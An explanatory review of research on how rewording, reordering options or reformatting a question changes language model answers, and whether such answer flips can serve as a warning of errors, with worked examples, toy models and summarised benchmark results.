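# Paraphrase and format sensitivity as a predictor of language model errors

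## What does it mean for an answer to depend on how the question is put?

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to answer a question differently when its wording or layout changes but its meaning does not. Researchers mostly treat it as a nuisance in testing, since irrelevant details can raise or lower a model's score. It may also help people detect errors, if a model's answers change more often on the questions it gets wrong. Someone who cannot look up the right answer could then ask a question in several ways and treat any difference between the replies as a warning.

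A tiny change in a prompt's wording can alter a model's answer. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from software development. A program asks GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to sort questions by the kind of thing they ask about, and supplies a short definition of each category. Adding an article ("a", "an" or "the") to one definition changes the category GPT-3.5 returns. A software library assembles the prompt where the developer can't see it, so the developer has little chance of finding the cause.

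### From prompt to answer

A prompt is the text that a model receives. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) describes how a model turns a prompt into an answer. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The first layer turns each token into a long list of numbers and adds information about its position. Each later layer recombines these lists, and each position draws only on the tokens to its left. An output layer uses the list at the last position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program selects one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

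A language model can choose the most probable token at each step (deterministic decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities it assigns (sampling). Under sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers on different tries, so a study of wording has to remove this variation or at least measure it separately.

A language model processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens, and no step checks whether two prompts mean the same thing. A synonym or an extra space changes the tokens, which affects every later step. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) notes that even near-identical strings can be split into different token sequences. Whether the answer also changes depends partly on how close the probabilities of the leading candidates were. A small shift can reverse the order of two candidates at 48 and 45 percent, but will rarely do so when they are at 97 and 1 percent.

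In experiments by Liu and Chu, language models' internal representations of prompts with the same meaning grew further apart through the layers. The researchers put the same questions into 12 different templates, each a fixed frame of text with a slot for the question. Inside Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, the distance between the resulting representations grew from near zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Image classifiers show the opposite pattern. In one that Liu and Chu trained on photographs in ten categories, representations of pictures from the same category drew closer through most of the network.

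Liu and Chu relate the change in the answer to the distance between the two prompts' internal representations, h₀ and h₁. To a first approximation, the difference in the log probability of the next token is at most the size of the gradient at h₀ (how steeply the log probability responds to small changes there) multiplied by that distance. Because this is only an upper limit, the answers can be the same even when the distance is large, so measuring the distance alone would not settle the cause. An intervention provides better evidence. When Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell. Their largest model had only four billion parameters, so the finding may not carry over unchanged to the leading systems.

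*Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare models across languages, argues that paraphrases are usually similar in meaning but not identical, and that no theory requires a model to give them similar probabilities. This argument concerns the probability of the sentences themselves. A model may reasonably rate a plain question as more likely English than a stilted rewording of it. The argument does not extend to the model's answers, because a question with one right answer keeps that answer under any fair rewording.

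Researchers have to check that a rewording is fair, meaning that it asks for the same information as the original. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the rewordings and then judge whether each asked for exactly the same information. A second model tested whether the original and the rewording each implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs that passed these checks and accepted 92 to 98 percent of them, depending on the dataset. Even after careful filtering, a few answers may change because the rewording asked something different, and those answers may be correct.

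### Three ways to vary a question

Prompt variants are versions of a question that differ in form but should have the same answer. Three kinds matter here, and one multiple-choice question can illustrate all of them.

| Version | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Original | Which planet has the shortest year? A. Mars B. Mercury C. Venus D. Earth |
| Paraphrase | Which planet takes the least time to go once round the Sun? A. Mars B. Mercury C. Venus D. Earth |
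| Option reordering | Which planet has the shortest year? A. Venus B. Earth C. Mars D. Mercury |
| Format change | WHICH PLANET HAS THE SHORTEST YEAR? (A) MARS; (B) MERCURY; (C) VENUS; (D) EARTH |

The right answer is Mercury in every version. Its letter changes from B to D in the reordered version, so answers have to be compared by content rather than by letter. A model that replies "B" to both the original and the reordered version has switched from Mercury to Earth.

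A paraphrase replaces words and may slightly change the meaning. Reordering the options keeps the words but moves the options to new positions and letters. A format change alters only separators, casing, spacing or notation, so a different answer is least likely to be due to a change in what was asked. Research tends to follow the same division; *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), for instance, reviews work on formatting separately from work on paraphrases.

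A trivial format change can shift a model's score substantially, as Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*. Evaluators often show a model a few solved examples before the real question. Su and colleagues kept the examples and questions the same and varied only the character between the examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.6 percent with "@" and 33.0 percent with "?". The question mark was an unusually bad choice, since GPT-4o averaged 69.3 percent over all the characters.

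### Accuracy and agreement

Those figures are accuracies, meaning the share of questions a model gets right. Computing accuracy requires an answer key, but agreement can be measured without one by comparing the model's answers with one another.

For one question, agreement is the share of pairs of variants that receive the same answer. With n variants there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) used this measure to test whether models filled in the same fact under different phrasings. Suppose four variants receive the answers A, A, A, B, where the letters stand for different answers, not positions on a list. The three A's form three matching pairs out of six, so agreement is 0.5. Some studies instead report the share of variants that receive the majority answer, which here is 0.75, so the two measures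 are not interchangeable.

A simpler test is to check whether all variants received the same answer, but the result depends on how many variants the tester tries. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that the proportion of questions with a single consistent answer fell steadily as the number of paraphrases rose from none to five. Pairwise agreement does not fall merely because variants are added, since it estimates the chance that two randomly chosen variants receive the same answer.

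High agreement does not prove accuracy. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each type of fact, whatever the question was about. It had 100 percent agreement but only 23.1 percent accuracy. BERT-large, a language model of that period, had 61.1 percent agreement and 48.1 percent accuracy. Errica and colleagues measure, without an answer key, how widely a model's predictions spread over the possible answers when the prompt changes. They also note that this measure does not necessarily track performance.

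### Answer flips and correctness flips

An answer flip is a change in the model's answer between two variants of one question. A correctness flip is a change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Identifying a correctness flip requires the answer key.

In the earlier example, the model answered A, A, A, B. If A is right, the model made one mistake in four, and the majority answer is correct. If B is right, it made three mistakes, and the majority answer is wrong. If C is right, all four replies are wrong, so the model changed its answer without changing whether it was correct. The replies and their agreement of 0.5 are the same in all three cases, so a person without the answer key could not tell the cases apart.

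Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, built a measure on correctness flips, using reasoning problems with two possible answers. Let θ be the share of a problem's paraphrases that a model gets right. The chance that the model gets two randomly drawn paraphrases both right or both wrong is θ² + (1 − θ)², and the model's score is the average over all problems. Two models with 80 percent accuracy can score differently. One gets every wording of 80 percent of the problems right and every wording of the rest wrong, so it scores 1. Its mistakes are all stable errors, meaning wrong answers that a model gives under every variant tried, so rewording would expose none of them. The other gets four out of five wordings of every problem right, so it scores 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Rewording would raise doubt about its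 answers to every problem, including the 80 percent of replies that were right.

Average accuracy can stay the same even when rewording a question changes individual answers. Faghih and colleagues found that one small model had the same accuracy on a set of factual questions under the original wording as under a majority vote across wordings. The two verdicts differed on 23 percent of the questions, but gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

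### Grading a warning

One can turn agreement into a warning score by subtracting it from 1, then measure how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong answers have scores of 0.5 and 0, and two right answers both have 0. Of the four pairings of a wrong answer with a right one, two rank correctly and two are ties because one wrong answer never changed, so AUROC is 0.75 instead of 1.

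In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used a related test, which samples several answers to an unchanged prompt and measures how far they differ in meaning. It reached an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. They note that it does not suit consistent errors learned from the training data.

Calibration error measures how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Both *CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warn against relying on calibration error alone. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and reports 80 percent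 confidence on every one has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

Researchers can compute both measures only on questions with known answers. Anyone who relies on the warning elsewhere assumes that it works equally well there. That assumption is harder to defend once the model has changed.

### When a model supplies its own answer key

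Self-training is an old method for making do with few checked answers. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which a classifier labels new examples itself, keeps the labels in which its confidence exceeds a threshold, and learns from them alongside the checked data. These labels are called pseudo-labels because the model's own answers are used in place of verified ones.

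Language models now learn this way without any checked answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a procedure in which the model answers a question many times, the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, and training favours the responses that match it. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) describes a growing family of such methods. Some of them also use agreement across variants of a question, according to *Learning What to Practice* (2026). Training that rewards a model for giving consistent answers, without using checked answers, is called consistency training.

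Self-generated labels have a practical appeal. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that training on checked answers is limited to existing labelled data or to fields where a program can verify the result. They add that training on self-generated labels often recovers most of the improvement that checked answers bring, but they expect it to fail where many questions share an error, as with a widely held misconception.

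Without an answer key, nobody can compute accuracy, identify correctness flips or calculate an AUROC. Answer flips are still visible, and consistency training removes them. If training changes the answers A, A, A, B to A, A, A, A, agreement rises from 0.5 to 1 whether A or B is correct. Training has fixed a mistake if A is correct, but if B is correct, it has replaced the only correct answer with a fourth wrong one and made the error stable. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that, without outside supervision, a wrong but decisive majority vote can look highly reliable.

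Do answer flips predict errors well enough to serve as a warning? And when training eliminates the flips, does it also eliminate the errors, or do the errors remain without the warning?

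## Why would a changed answer point to an error?

If a question has one right answer and two variants of the prompt receive different answers, at least one of those answers is wrong. The disagreement alone does not show whether a user should trust the answer they would otherwise have kept, which is usually the reply to the original wording or the majority answer. A changed answer is a useful warning only if the kept answer is wrong more often when the variants disagree than when they agree.

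### Flips and small margins

A toy model, which does not describe any real system, illustrates why a changed answer could point to an error. Suppose a language model is choosing between two answers, and the margin, m, is the log-odds of the leading answer over its rival under the original wording. Each rewording adds normally distributed noise to the margin, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The answer flips when the noise pushes the margin below zero, which happens with probability Φ(−m), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

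| Margin m | Probability of the leading answer | Rewordings that flip it | At least one flip in four rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 31% | 77% |
| 1 | 73% | 16% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 2.3% | 9% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The last column assumes that noise is independent across rewordings. Under that assumption, a flip is strong evidence of a small margin. But the calculation doesn't depend on which answer is right, so flips predict errors only to the extent that small margins do.

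A flip is weaker evidence of a small margin when the noise is larger. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the flip rate at m = 3 rises from 0.1 percent to about 7 percent. Real rewordings vary in how much they disturb a model. Srikanth and colleagues found that RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, was less consistent on human-written paraphrases than on machine-written ones in three of their four datasets. The human paraphrases also differed more from the original sentences in vocabulary and grammar.

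The basic condition for a flip holds outside the toy model. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) studies the case where the prompt stays the same but the numerical precision changes. The top token changes if and only if a rival's score rises relative to it by more than the original margin between them. In practice, whether a token changed depended mainly on this margin, not on the size of the accumulated internal error.

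Changes to the prompt show a similar pattern. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, took French test questions and removed apostrophes, removed accents or added keyboard typos, altering up to about 10 percent of the words. They sorted each model's originally correct answers into four equal groups by the gap in probability between the top two options. In five of the six models, 83 to 97 percent of the changes from right to wrong fell in the group with the smallest gaps, compared with the quarter or so expected if the gap made no difference. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, 63 to 73 percent did.

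Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tried heavier changes, such as rearranging sentences and adding distracting information. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of 500 MMLU questions correctly in their original form. Of the 2,394 rewrites of those 399 questions, 193 changed its answer to a wrong one. The margin on the original question predicted which rewrites did this, with an AUROC of 0.869 for Qwen3-32B and 0.787 for Gemma 4 31B. These figures compare rewrites that made a right answer wrong with rewrites that did not, so they do not measure how well margins separate wrong answers from right ones.

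Both results start from questions the model got right. They show that right answers with small margins change easily, but they don't show whether answers with small margins are more often wrong in the first place.

### When small margins go with errors

If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, answers with smaller margins are wrong more often. Answers with a margin of 0.5 are wrong 38 percent of the time, and those with a margin of 3 are wrong 5 percent of the time. If a test contains equal numbers of both, 21 percent of the original answers are wrong overall. After one rewording of each question, the original answer is wrong on about 38 percent of the questions whose answers changed and 18 percent of those whose answers did not. A changed answer therefore signals a higher chance of error, although most of the original answers to those questions are still right. If the small-margin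 and large-margin answers had the same error rate, just as many answers would change, but the changes would not predict errors.

*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves a theorem linking disagreement to error in a related setting, where classifiers come from repeated runs of the same training procedure with different random choices. If the classifiers taken together are well calibrated, the rate at which two of them disagree equals their error rate, on average over those random choices.

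Suppose that, on each question in a set, 80 percent of the runs choose answer A and 20 percent choose B. If the model is calibrated, A is right on 80 percent of these questions and B on the other 20 percent. Two runs on the same question disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A randomly chosen run is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32.

The same calculation applies to different wordings given to one model if the share of wordings favouring an answer matches the chance that the answer is right. The theorem does not guarantee this match. Separate training runs at least differ in how they learned, but every wording goes to the same model, so any false beliefs it has can affect all of its answers.

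The counts that Yu and colleagues report allow a rough check. With the heavier edits, every model's original answers were wrong more often on questions where the answer flipped (42 to 54 percent, depending on the model) than on questions where it did not (18 to 35 percent).

The first range lies close to one half because, on questions where two variants disagree, their error rates must add up to at least 100 percent. If neither wording has an advantage, each answer is wrong at least half the time, which is more than the usual error rate of any model that is right more often than not. The original French wording did have an advantage over the misspelt one, and its error rate was slightly below half in most of the models.

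This reasoning does not apply to the majority answer, the one the model gives to the most variants. That answer could be right on every question, even when the model answers some variants differently.

### How much of the error comes from phrasing?

How well flips warn of a wrong majority answer depends on how a model's mistakes are spread across questions. Srikanth and colleagues' consistency score, based on the share θ of each problem's paraphrases that a model gets right, captures part of this. It can be rewritten as

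P = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)],

where E denotes the average over problems and 2θ(1 − θ) is the chance that two random paraphrases differ in correctness. At 80 percent accuracy, the extremes are the two cases described earlier: θ = 0.8 on every problem (P = 0.68), or θ always 0 or 1 (P = 1).

Flips can help predict wrong majority answers only when some problems are more sensitive to wording than others and the majority is wrong more often on the sensitive ones. Neither extreme meets this condition. If θ is 0.8 on every problem, answers flip often, but a majority vote over enough paraphrases is right every time. If every θ is 0 or 1, the majority answer is wrong on a fifth of the problems, but answers never flip.

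Suppose that θ is 1 on 70 percent of problems, 0.5 on 20 percent and 0 on the remaining 10 percent. Accuracy is again 80 percent, and P is 0.9. Half of the wrong replies come from problems where rewording changes the answer, and the other half are stable errors.

Srikanth and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in correctness is due to phrasing. Score each reply 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Within one problem the variance of these scores is θ(1 − θ). Across all replies it is A(1 − A), where A is overall accuracy. The share due to phrasing is

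E[θ(1 − θ)] / A(1 − A).

This share is 100 percent when every θ is 0.8 and zero when every θ is 0 or 1. In the mixed example it is 0.05/0.16, or 31 percent, even though half of the wrong replies came from problems that were sensitive to wording, so a share of variance is not the same as a share of errors.

Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems. The accuracy and consistency they report for RoBERTa imply that phrasing accounted for 37 to 45 percent of the variance in correctness, depending on the dataset, so most of the variance came from differences between problems. RoBERTa is a small, older model that was fine-tuned on each task, and current systems may differ greatly.

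*Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variance into parts due to question difficulty, prompt form and differences between runs, to separate the effect of phrasing from the randomness of sampling.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tests whether rewording a question changes the correctness of a model's answer more often than resampling does. Four models answered questions from three benchmarks in seven equivalent wordings, with five samples for each wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, correctness differed more often between answers to different wordings than between answers to the same wording. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on a benchmark where it got only about 1 percent of the questions right, which left little room for correctness to vary. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness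 6.6 percent of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2 percent of the time when it changed.

### Why wording has an effect at all

The toy model treats the effect of wording as random noise and does not explain its source. One explanation is that prompt sensitivity is a form of generalization error, a failure to apply what was learned from some examples to others of the same kind. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping from Meaning* that the answer to a question depends on its meaning, while a language model learns from sequences of tokens. A model may learn to link particular phrasings to an answer without linking their shared meaning to it.

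On this view, the reply to one wording is a poor guide to how the model would answer across all wordings. Cox and colleagues define the model's overall answer distribution as the average over wordings and estimate it by sampling replies to several paraphrases. They then split the spread of the replies into variation between paraphrases and variation within each one. Even if the wording has no effect, some variation between paraphrases arises by chance, and it should make up about 17 percent of the total with two paraphrases and six samples of each.

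On a set of trivia questions, the figure was 34 percent for Llama 2-Base, which was trained only to predict text, and 38 percent for Llama 2-Chat, the version further trained on human feedback. Cox and colleagues conclude that the base model generalizes well and that later training may make a model more dependent on phrasing. The small difference between the two figures is only weak evidence for the effect of later training. The base model's figure is twice the level expected by chance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it generalizes well.

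The generalization account gives a plausible reason why flips would accompany errors. A model trained on many phrasings of a fact should favor the right answer by a large margin under most of them. If it was trained on only one or two, an unfamiliar wording may leave the right answer only slightly more probable than a wrong one, or less probable. This would also fit Cox and colleagues' finding that sampling across paraphrases improves the detection of wrong answers.

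The same account implies that the original wording may be the better one. Averaging over wordings, as Cox and colleagues do, gives an awkward paraphrase the same weight as a familiar question. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that when small models received rephrased science questions, some changed answers corrected mistakes caused by unnatural wording, while others replaced right answers that the model had reached only because the original phrasing was favourable. The net effect depended on how closely the original phrasing matched the model's training text.

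Researchers who study the internals of language models look for the point at which a rewording starts to matter. Liu and Chu copied a model's internal state from one wording into its processing of another, and this had more effect in later layers. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the right answer differed between two wordings by 2.49 on average. Copying the state a quarter of the way through the network reduced the difference to 1.66, and copying it three-quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73.

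Liu and Chu measured the probability of one answer, but a flip depends on the gap between two, so their result does not show that the internal differences change the answer. For example, a template that makes every option less likely by the same factor does not change the answer. They also found that, in most of their models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. Much of the effect of rewording on a model's scores may therefore have little to do with which option is right.

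Hu and colleagues studied flips themselves, in larger models. They first used a linear approximation to estimate, from the change in the model's internal state halfway through the network, how far a rewrite would shift each margin. For Qwen3-32B, this estimate predicted broken answers with an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.869 for the margin alone.

Adding two measurements to the margin raised the AUROC to 0.953 for Qwen3-32B and 0.910 for Gemma 4 31B. The first was the distance between the internal states for the original and the rewrite at a later layer, and the second was how much that distance grew over the next few layers.

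The two measurements can also distinguish between rewrites of the same question, which the original margin cannot do. For 92 questions, some rewrites broke Qwen3-32B's answer and others did not. When Hu and colleagues paired a harmful rewrite with a harmless one, the two measurements combined ranked the harmful one higher in 81 percent of pairs. But the improvement over the margin is less certain on new questions. On a second set, the original combined score was 0.926 for Qwen3-32B, below the margin's 0.956, though only 15 rewrites in that set broke an answer.

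The direction of the internal change mattered as well as its size. In 72 cases where a rewrite had broken Qwen3-32B's answer, Hu and colleagues moved the model's internal state halfway back towards its state for the original question. This restored the right answer in 51 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for random shifts of the same size. The harmful direction also depended on the rest of the prompt. When they put the answer options in four different orders, 28 of 32 harmful rewrites broke the answer in only one order, and none did so in all four. Someone who sees only the answers can therefore reasonably treat the effect of a rewording as noise, even though it has definite causes inside the model.

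### Where the argument breaks down

A model can have a large margin in favour of a wrong answer. In the toy model, a false belief with a margin of 3 flips under about one rewording in 700, as often as a true belief with the same margin. Such errors are common in some models. Among the systems that Yu and colleagues tested, the share of all answers that were wrong despite a confidence of at least 80 percent ranged from 2.8 percent in Qwen3-32B to 24.6 percent in Gemma-3-4B.

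Flips also miss most errors when the edits to the question are slight. In the same experiment, the heavier French edits changed the answer on only 9 to 17 percent of the questions each model had originally got wrong. Each question had only one of these variants. Testing more would have caught more mistakes, but not the stable errors.

The argument also fails when a flip comes from a bias that has nothing to do with knowledge. *PSF-Med* (2026) examines 158 cases in which MedGemma 4B, a model that answers questions about medical images, changed its answer to a yes-or-no question after a paraphrase. It separates the model's internal activity into features and identifies one that responds to formal clinical language but not to casual phrasing. This feature was consistently among those that changed most between the two versions of a question. That doesn't prove the feature caused the flips, but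 if tone does affect the answer, it would produce flips whether or not the model had read the image correctly.

Suppose the toy model has such a bias, and formal phrasing shifts its log-odds by 6 towards "yes". The model answers a set of casually phrased questions with "no" at a margin of 3. If it is well calibrated, 95 percent of those answers are right. A formal paraphrase then favours "yes" by a margin of 3, so formal paraphrases would flip all but the few answers where random noise cancelled the bias, and almost every warning of an error would be false. A preference for options in a particular position can do the same when the options are reordered. If every variant is formal, the bias produces the same "yes" almost every time, and the resulting errors look stable.

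## Are answers that change under rewording more often wrong?

Answers that change under rewording are usually wrong more often than answers that stay the same, provided the model gets most questions right. The relation can reverse for a model that gets few right, depending on what counts as a change.

The broadest evidence comes from Faghih and colleagues, who gave 13 models paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. SimpleQA has short factual questions that most of the models failed, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite misconceptions. GSM8K has school-level word problems, and MATH-500 has harder mathematics. The models ranged from Qwen-3 0.6B, which has 600 million parameters, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. All used deterministic decoding.

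### What rewording changed

For every model and benchmark, average accuracy across wordings was within about 7 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording. Grades on individual questions were much less stable. In the worst case, 47 percent of questions had answers with conflicting grades across wordings. The grade for the answer to the original wording differed from the majority grade on up to 23 percent of questions.

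On GSM8K, the majority vote overturned 1.9 percent of GPT-4.1's right answers and corrected 22.4 percent of its wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 6.9 and 36.7 percent. Both models had few wrong answers to correct, so accuracy rose by only 1.5 points for GPT-3.5 and fell by 0.4 for GPT-4.1. On SimpleQA, where GPT-3.5 answered only 9 percent of the original questions correctly, the vote overturned 41.5 percent of its right answers and corrected 1.6 percent of the others.

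On the factual benchmarks, this vote was among grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted) rather than answers. If five wordings produce the right answer twice and three different wrong answers once each, the majority grade is "incorrect", even though the right answer is the most common. Someone without an answer key would choose the most common answer, so they might do better than these figures suggest.

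### Does a change signal an error?

Faghih and colleagues report how often grades differed across wordings, separately for questions whose original answer was right and for the rest. One can use those rates to calculate how often the original answer was wrong when the grades differed and when they did not.

| Benchmark | Model | Original answer not right, all grades the same | Original answer not right, grades differed |
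|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 16% | 43% |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-4o | 34% | 58% |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-3 32B | 32% | 41% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1 | 5% | 8% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o | 5% | 10% |
| GSM8K | Qwen-3 32B | 5% | 8% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 | 59% | 67% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | 86% | 73% |
| SimpleQA | Qwen-3 32B | 97% | 95% |

Refusals count as "not right" on TruthfulQA and SimpleQA. The results are approximate because the rates they are based on imply more disagreement than the paper's headline figures do. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, the rates imply disagreement on 30 percent of questions, while the headline figure is 21 percent.

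On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1's original answer was nearly three times as likely not to be right when its grade changed. On GSM8K the relative increase was smaller, and more than 90 percent of the original answers were right even when the grade changed. Some of those changes may come from faulty paraphrases. When the researchers also required GPT-5 to accept each paraphrase, the share of GSM8K questions on which the original and majority grades differed fell from 3.1 to 2.0 percent for GPT-4.1 but stayed at about 13 percent for GPT-3.5.

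On SimpleQA, most models show the reverse pattern. Of the 12 models that got any of the original questions right, 10 had conflicting grades more often when the original answer was right than when it was not. The same happened on TruthfulQA with the four least accurate models, all at 31 percent or below.

Low accuracy can produce this reversal by itself. If only one of two wordings gets a right answer, and each is equally likely to do so, the original is wrong half the time. That error rate is higher than usual for a model with 90 percent accuracy, but lower than usual for one with 10 percent accuracy.

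The reversal depends on comparing grades rather than answers. A model that names three different people in reply to three wordings, all of them wrong, is graded incorrect three times and so appears stable. Comparing its answers would expose the disagreement. Faghih and colleagues did this for the mathematics benchmarks, where a program can check whether two numbers are equal. On GSM8K, Qwen-3 0.6B's answers to two random wordings of a question differed in correctness 23 percent of the time, but they were different numbers 42 percent of the time. The gap is made up of pairs of different wrong numbers. For GPT-4.1, which made few mistakes, the figures were 8 and 10 percent.

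Only the comparison of numbers works without an answer key. Accuracy, the rates at which the majority overturns or corrects an answer, and the share of questions with conflicting grades all require one.

### Right on any wording, right on every wording

Faghih and colleagues also compare the share of questions a model gets right in at least one wording with the share it gets right in every wording. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 got 76 percent right in the original wording, 86 percent in at least one wording and 59 percent in every wording. For Qwen-3 4B, the figures were 36, 63 and 17 percent. The gap between the last two shares was widest for moderately accurate models and narrower for stronger ones. The GSM8K results are harder to use because the paper gives two different values, 70 and 87 percent, for the share of questions GPT-4.1 got right in every wording.

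The researchers treat the "at least one" figure as a measure of latent knowledge, meaning facts that a model has learned but does not always retrieve. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the answer is open-ended, because a model that knew only that the capital of France is a city, for example, would have thousands to choose from. But an unsure model has often narrowed the answer to a few candidates. If it picked at random among three candidates, one of them correct, it would have a 97 percent chance of being right at least once in nine attempts. The figure also rises as testers add wordings. For both reasons, it is safer to treat the figure as an upper limit on what a model knows.

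Faghih and colleagues tried to use this latent knowledge by telling seven models to write paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of the seven then gave more correct answers. GPT-3.5 went from answering 9.2 percent of questions correctly to 12.3 percent, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent because it declined far fewer questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19 to 15 percent.

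Larger models were generally more stable. Between the smallest and largest Qwen-3 models, the share of questions on which the original grade differed from the majority fell from 17.7 to 4.1 percent on GSM8K and from 21.9 to 13.7 percent on TruthfulQA. It rose from 9.1 to 15.0 percent on SimpleQA because the smallest model declined to answer about 90 percent of the questions, so its grade rarely changed.

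Letting a model reason at length before answering also helped on average. With reasoning turned on, Qwen-3 32B's rate fell from 13.7 to 9.5 percent on TruthfulQA and from 6.2 to 2.1 percent on MATH-500, but the rate rose from 15.0 to 20.5 percent on SimpleQA. One plausible explanation is that extra reasoning can help a model correct a calculation but not recall a fact it never learned.

### Comparing models and comparing questions

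*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* shows why it would be a mistake to rank models by how consistently they answer, even if larger models are both more accurate and more stable. It tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each question. On average, models gave more than one answer to 15 to 30 percent of questions.

Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, accuracy and consistency rose together, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, so the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate.

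Some of the small models' answers may not have depended on the questions. Falcon-7B, two versions of BLOOM and EuroLLM-1.7B, which come from three different developers, had identical accuracy on each of the six benchmarks, between 22 and 27 percent. One would expect this if all four always chose the same option number. Such a model is perfectly consistent under rewording, and a few of them could account for much of the negative correlation.

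Rewording matters less for ranking models by accuracy. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on paraphrased questions than on the originals, but most scores fell together, so the ranking hardly changed. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. Faghih and colleagues likewise found that accuracy on the original wording closely tracked average accuracy across paraphrases. One wording is therefore usually enough to tell which of two models is more accurate, unless their scores are close. The scores may still be a few points too high.

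A correlation across models cannot show whether a change under rewording is a sign that an individual answer is wrong, because one model could be more stable than another overall and still change its right and wrong answers equally often. Calculating AUROC separately for each model would reveal this.

### From agreement to a confidence score

The usual way to score an answer is to write several paraphrases of the question, get an answer to each, group the answers that mean the same thing, and take the share of answers in the largest group as the confidence. The method does not require access to the model's internals. It also works with format changes, such as different notations for the same table.

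*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) gives the example question "Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10th December 1993?" and the paraphrase "Which Lloyd Webber show made its U.S. debut on December 10, 1993?" Suppose five paraphrases receive the answers "Sunset Boulevard", "It was Sunset Boulevard", "Sunset Boulevard", "Cats" and "Aspects of Love". The first three count as the same answer, so the confidence in *Sunset Boulevard* is 3/5, or 0.6.

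Many studies use entropy instead, which also depends on how the remaining answers are spread. Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the groups, where p is each group's share of the answers. It is 0 when all the answers agree and log 5, about 1.61, when five answers all differ. Here it is 0.95. If the last two answers had both been "Cats", it would have been 0.67, although the largest group would still have held 60 percent of the answers. Taparia and colleagues also weight each answer by the probability that the model assigned to it.

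The choice of paraphraser can affect the result. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) studies a related task, finding ambiguous questions by rewriting them and checking how the answers vary. Rewriting with fixed rules, which swapped in synonyms and filled templates, gave an AUROC of 0.708, while rewriting with a language model gave 0.637. A language model may interpret a question as it rewrites it and keep only one reading, which removes the ambiguity. In error detection, this could hide a misreading that would otherwise have produced different answers.

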